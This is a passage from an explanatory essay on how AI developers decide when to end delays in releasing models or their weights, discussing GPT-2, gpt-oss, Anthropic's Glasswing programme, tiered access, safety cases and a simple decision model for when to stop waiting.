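OpenAI had promised in February to discuss its strategy again after six months, but it didn't specify what results would lead it to publish the model or keep it closed. "No strong evidence of misuse" was a reasonable ground for ending the delay, though well-hidden misuse might have left no strong evidence either. The two Brown University students published their version in August. After that, OpenAI's delay could still affect who used GPT-2 itself, but it could no longer keep a similar model from the public.

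### gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how the company retrained the model for malicious tasks, as a misuser might, and measured how dangerous it became. OpenAI could do this without sharing the weights, so it could still decide afterwards whether to release them.

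Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models tested came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But other open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI accepted that the release might add to what people could already do in biology, but concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it in August.

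OpenAI therefore had a clearer test for ending the wait than it had in 2019. It compared the model with what people could already get, and a large difference would presumably have extended the delay. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target, which is a good objection. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to two points more dangerous than any already available. After ten releases, the public could have a model 20 points more dangerous than the one it started with, without anyone breaking the rule. A comparison with existing models shows what one release adds, but a developer also needs a fixed limit to notice when many small additions have become a large one.

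OpenAI also set the test, ran it and judged the result under its internal framework. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting a comparable evaluation. OpenAI learned useful things about its own model, but its delay could not make competitors evaluate theirs in the same way.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's delay in 2026 went further, because it was meant to change the world the model would enter. Project Glasswing was an actual case of what Commey calls a defender-first window. Defenders found at least 10,000 flaws in real software, which tests on simulated networks could not have revealed. Anthropic and its partners could also count how many of these flaws the software's makers had fixed.

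On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. So Anthropic ended this wait because it could offer most of the model's abilities while holding back the riskiest, not because it had found the abilities harmless. The defenders' repairs presumably made the decision easier.

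The general release was still reversible, as the US government's order showed three days later. A developer that ends a delay this way gives customers access to the model and can still decide later whether to publish the weights, which would be irreversible.

Anthropic has not made that last decision, but Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in late August made it matter less. Anthropic can still choose what happens to its own weights, but it can no longer decide whether the public has an open model with comparable abilities. The release came less than five months into the wait, and the benefit of waiting depends on how much defenders had repaired by then.

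### Release by tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels where Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work, wants to replace such improvised delays with a standing system. Under its proposal, a developer would classify each model by the risk it showed in tests. Most models could stay fully open, including many that people can already download. For a frontier model above a set risk threshold, the developer would open access in steps, each requiring evidence that the step was safe enough.

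Two of the middle steps differ in whether researchers receive a copy of the model. Under verified access, vetted researchers may download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank admit only approved scientists. A sandbox is a controlled environment in which researchers can experiment with a model without holding the file. Verified access allows deeper research, but someone can leak a downloaded copy, as happened with LLaMA within a week of Meta sharing it with researchers. A sandbox is therefore the better choice for a developer that wants to keep the decision open, even though it rules out some experiments and somebody has to pay to run it.

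Outside researchers could use either step to learn what the developer's own staff missed. They could also test protections designed for open weights, such as training a model to resist tampering, or "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues admit that these methods are at an early stage. If one of them worked reliably, or if people could trace a misused copy to its source, successors would have a good reason to open models that are too risky to open now.

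The wait would end when credible evidence showed that safeguards and defences were good enough for the next step. Özcan and colleagues accept that for some models this may never happen, and that most of the world would then go without them. They don't settle who would decide that the evidence is good enough. They hope for common standards from the government institutes that test AI, but note that these institutes have different priorities. Without a decision-maker or a date, a model could remain on a middle step just because nobody asked to move it to the next one.

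### When to stop waiting

A developer that promises to publish a model "when it is safe" may never publish it. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Krueger didn't expect any amount of investment to change this soon. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

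A usable rule has to name a risk that people are prepared to accept. Britain's AI Security Institute uses a method from engineering called a safety case, which sets out a precise claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two. A developer might claim that a person without laboratory training, given the model's weights and a month to retrain them, could not complete certain steps towards a biological weapon. Outsiders can challenge such a claim, and successors can check whether it has become true. Many companies already have similar safety policies, which require stated precautions when a model crosses a stated threshold, but Zhang notes that it is unclear whether companies would follow them under pressure.

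The rule should also depend on how quickly the chance to decide is disappearing. Suppose that, in the example, the chance of being right rises by six percentage points each year instead of jumping at the end. Waiting another year then adds 6 to the value of the decision, but that value falls to 40 if others act first. If others act at a yearly rate of 20%, the expected loss from waiting equals the gain once the chance of being right reaches 70%, after about 20 months. Deciding then is worth about 61, slightly more than deciding at once, while waiting the full five years is worth only 58. At a 5% rate, waiting all five years is better.

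Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but some events clearly change them. If a rival announces a similar model or a thief gets into the developer's systems, the developer should bring its review forward. If someone publishes an equivalent open model, much of the reason for waiting is gone, though some remains if the withheld model is cheaper to run or easier to misuse. If a year of tests has produced nothing new, another year of the same tests probably won't either.

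A review date and a named reviewer work better if someone who doesn't profit from the decision can see the reasons for it. The developer should also decide in advance what happens if the date passes without a decision. A good default is to widen hosted or sandboxed access by one step at each missed review and keep the weights closed until somebody decides. Publishing the weights automatically would be irreversible, and leaving access unchanged would reward a company that earns money from the closed model for never holding the review.
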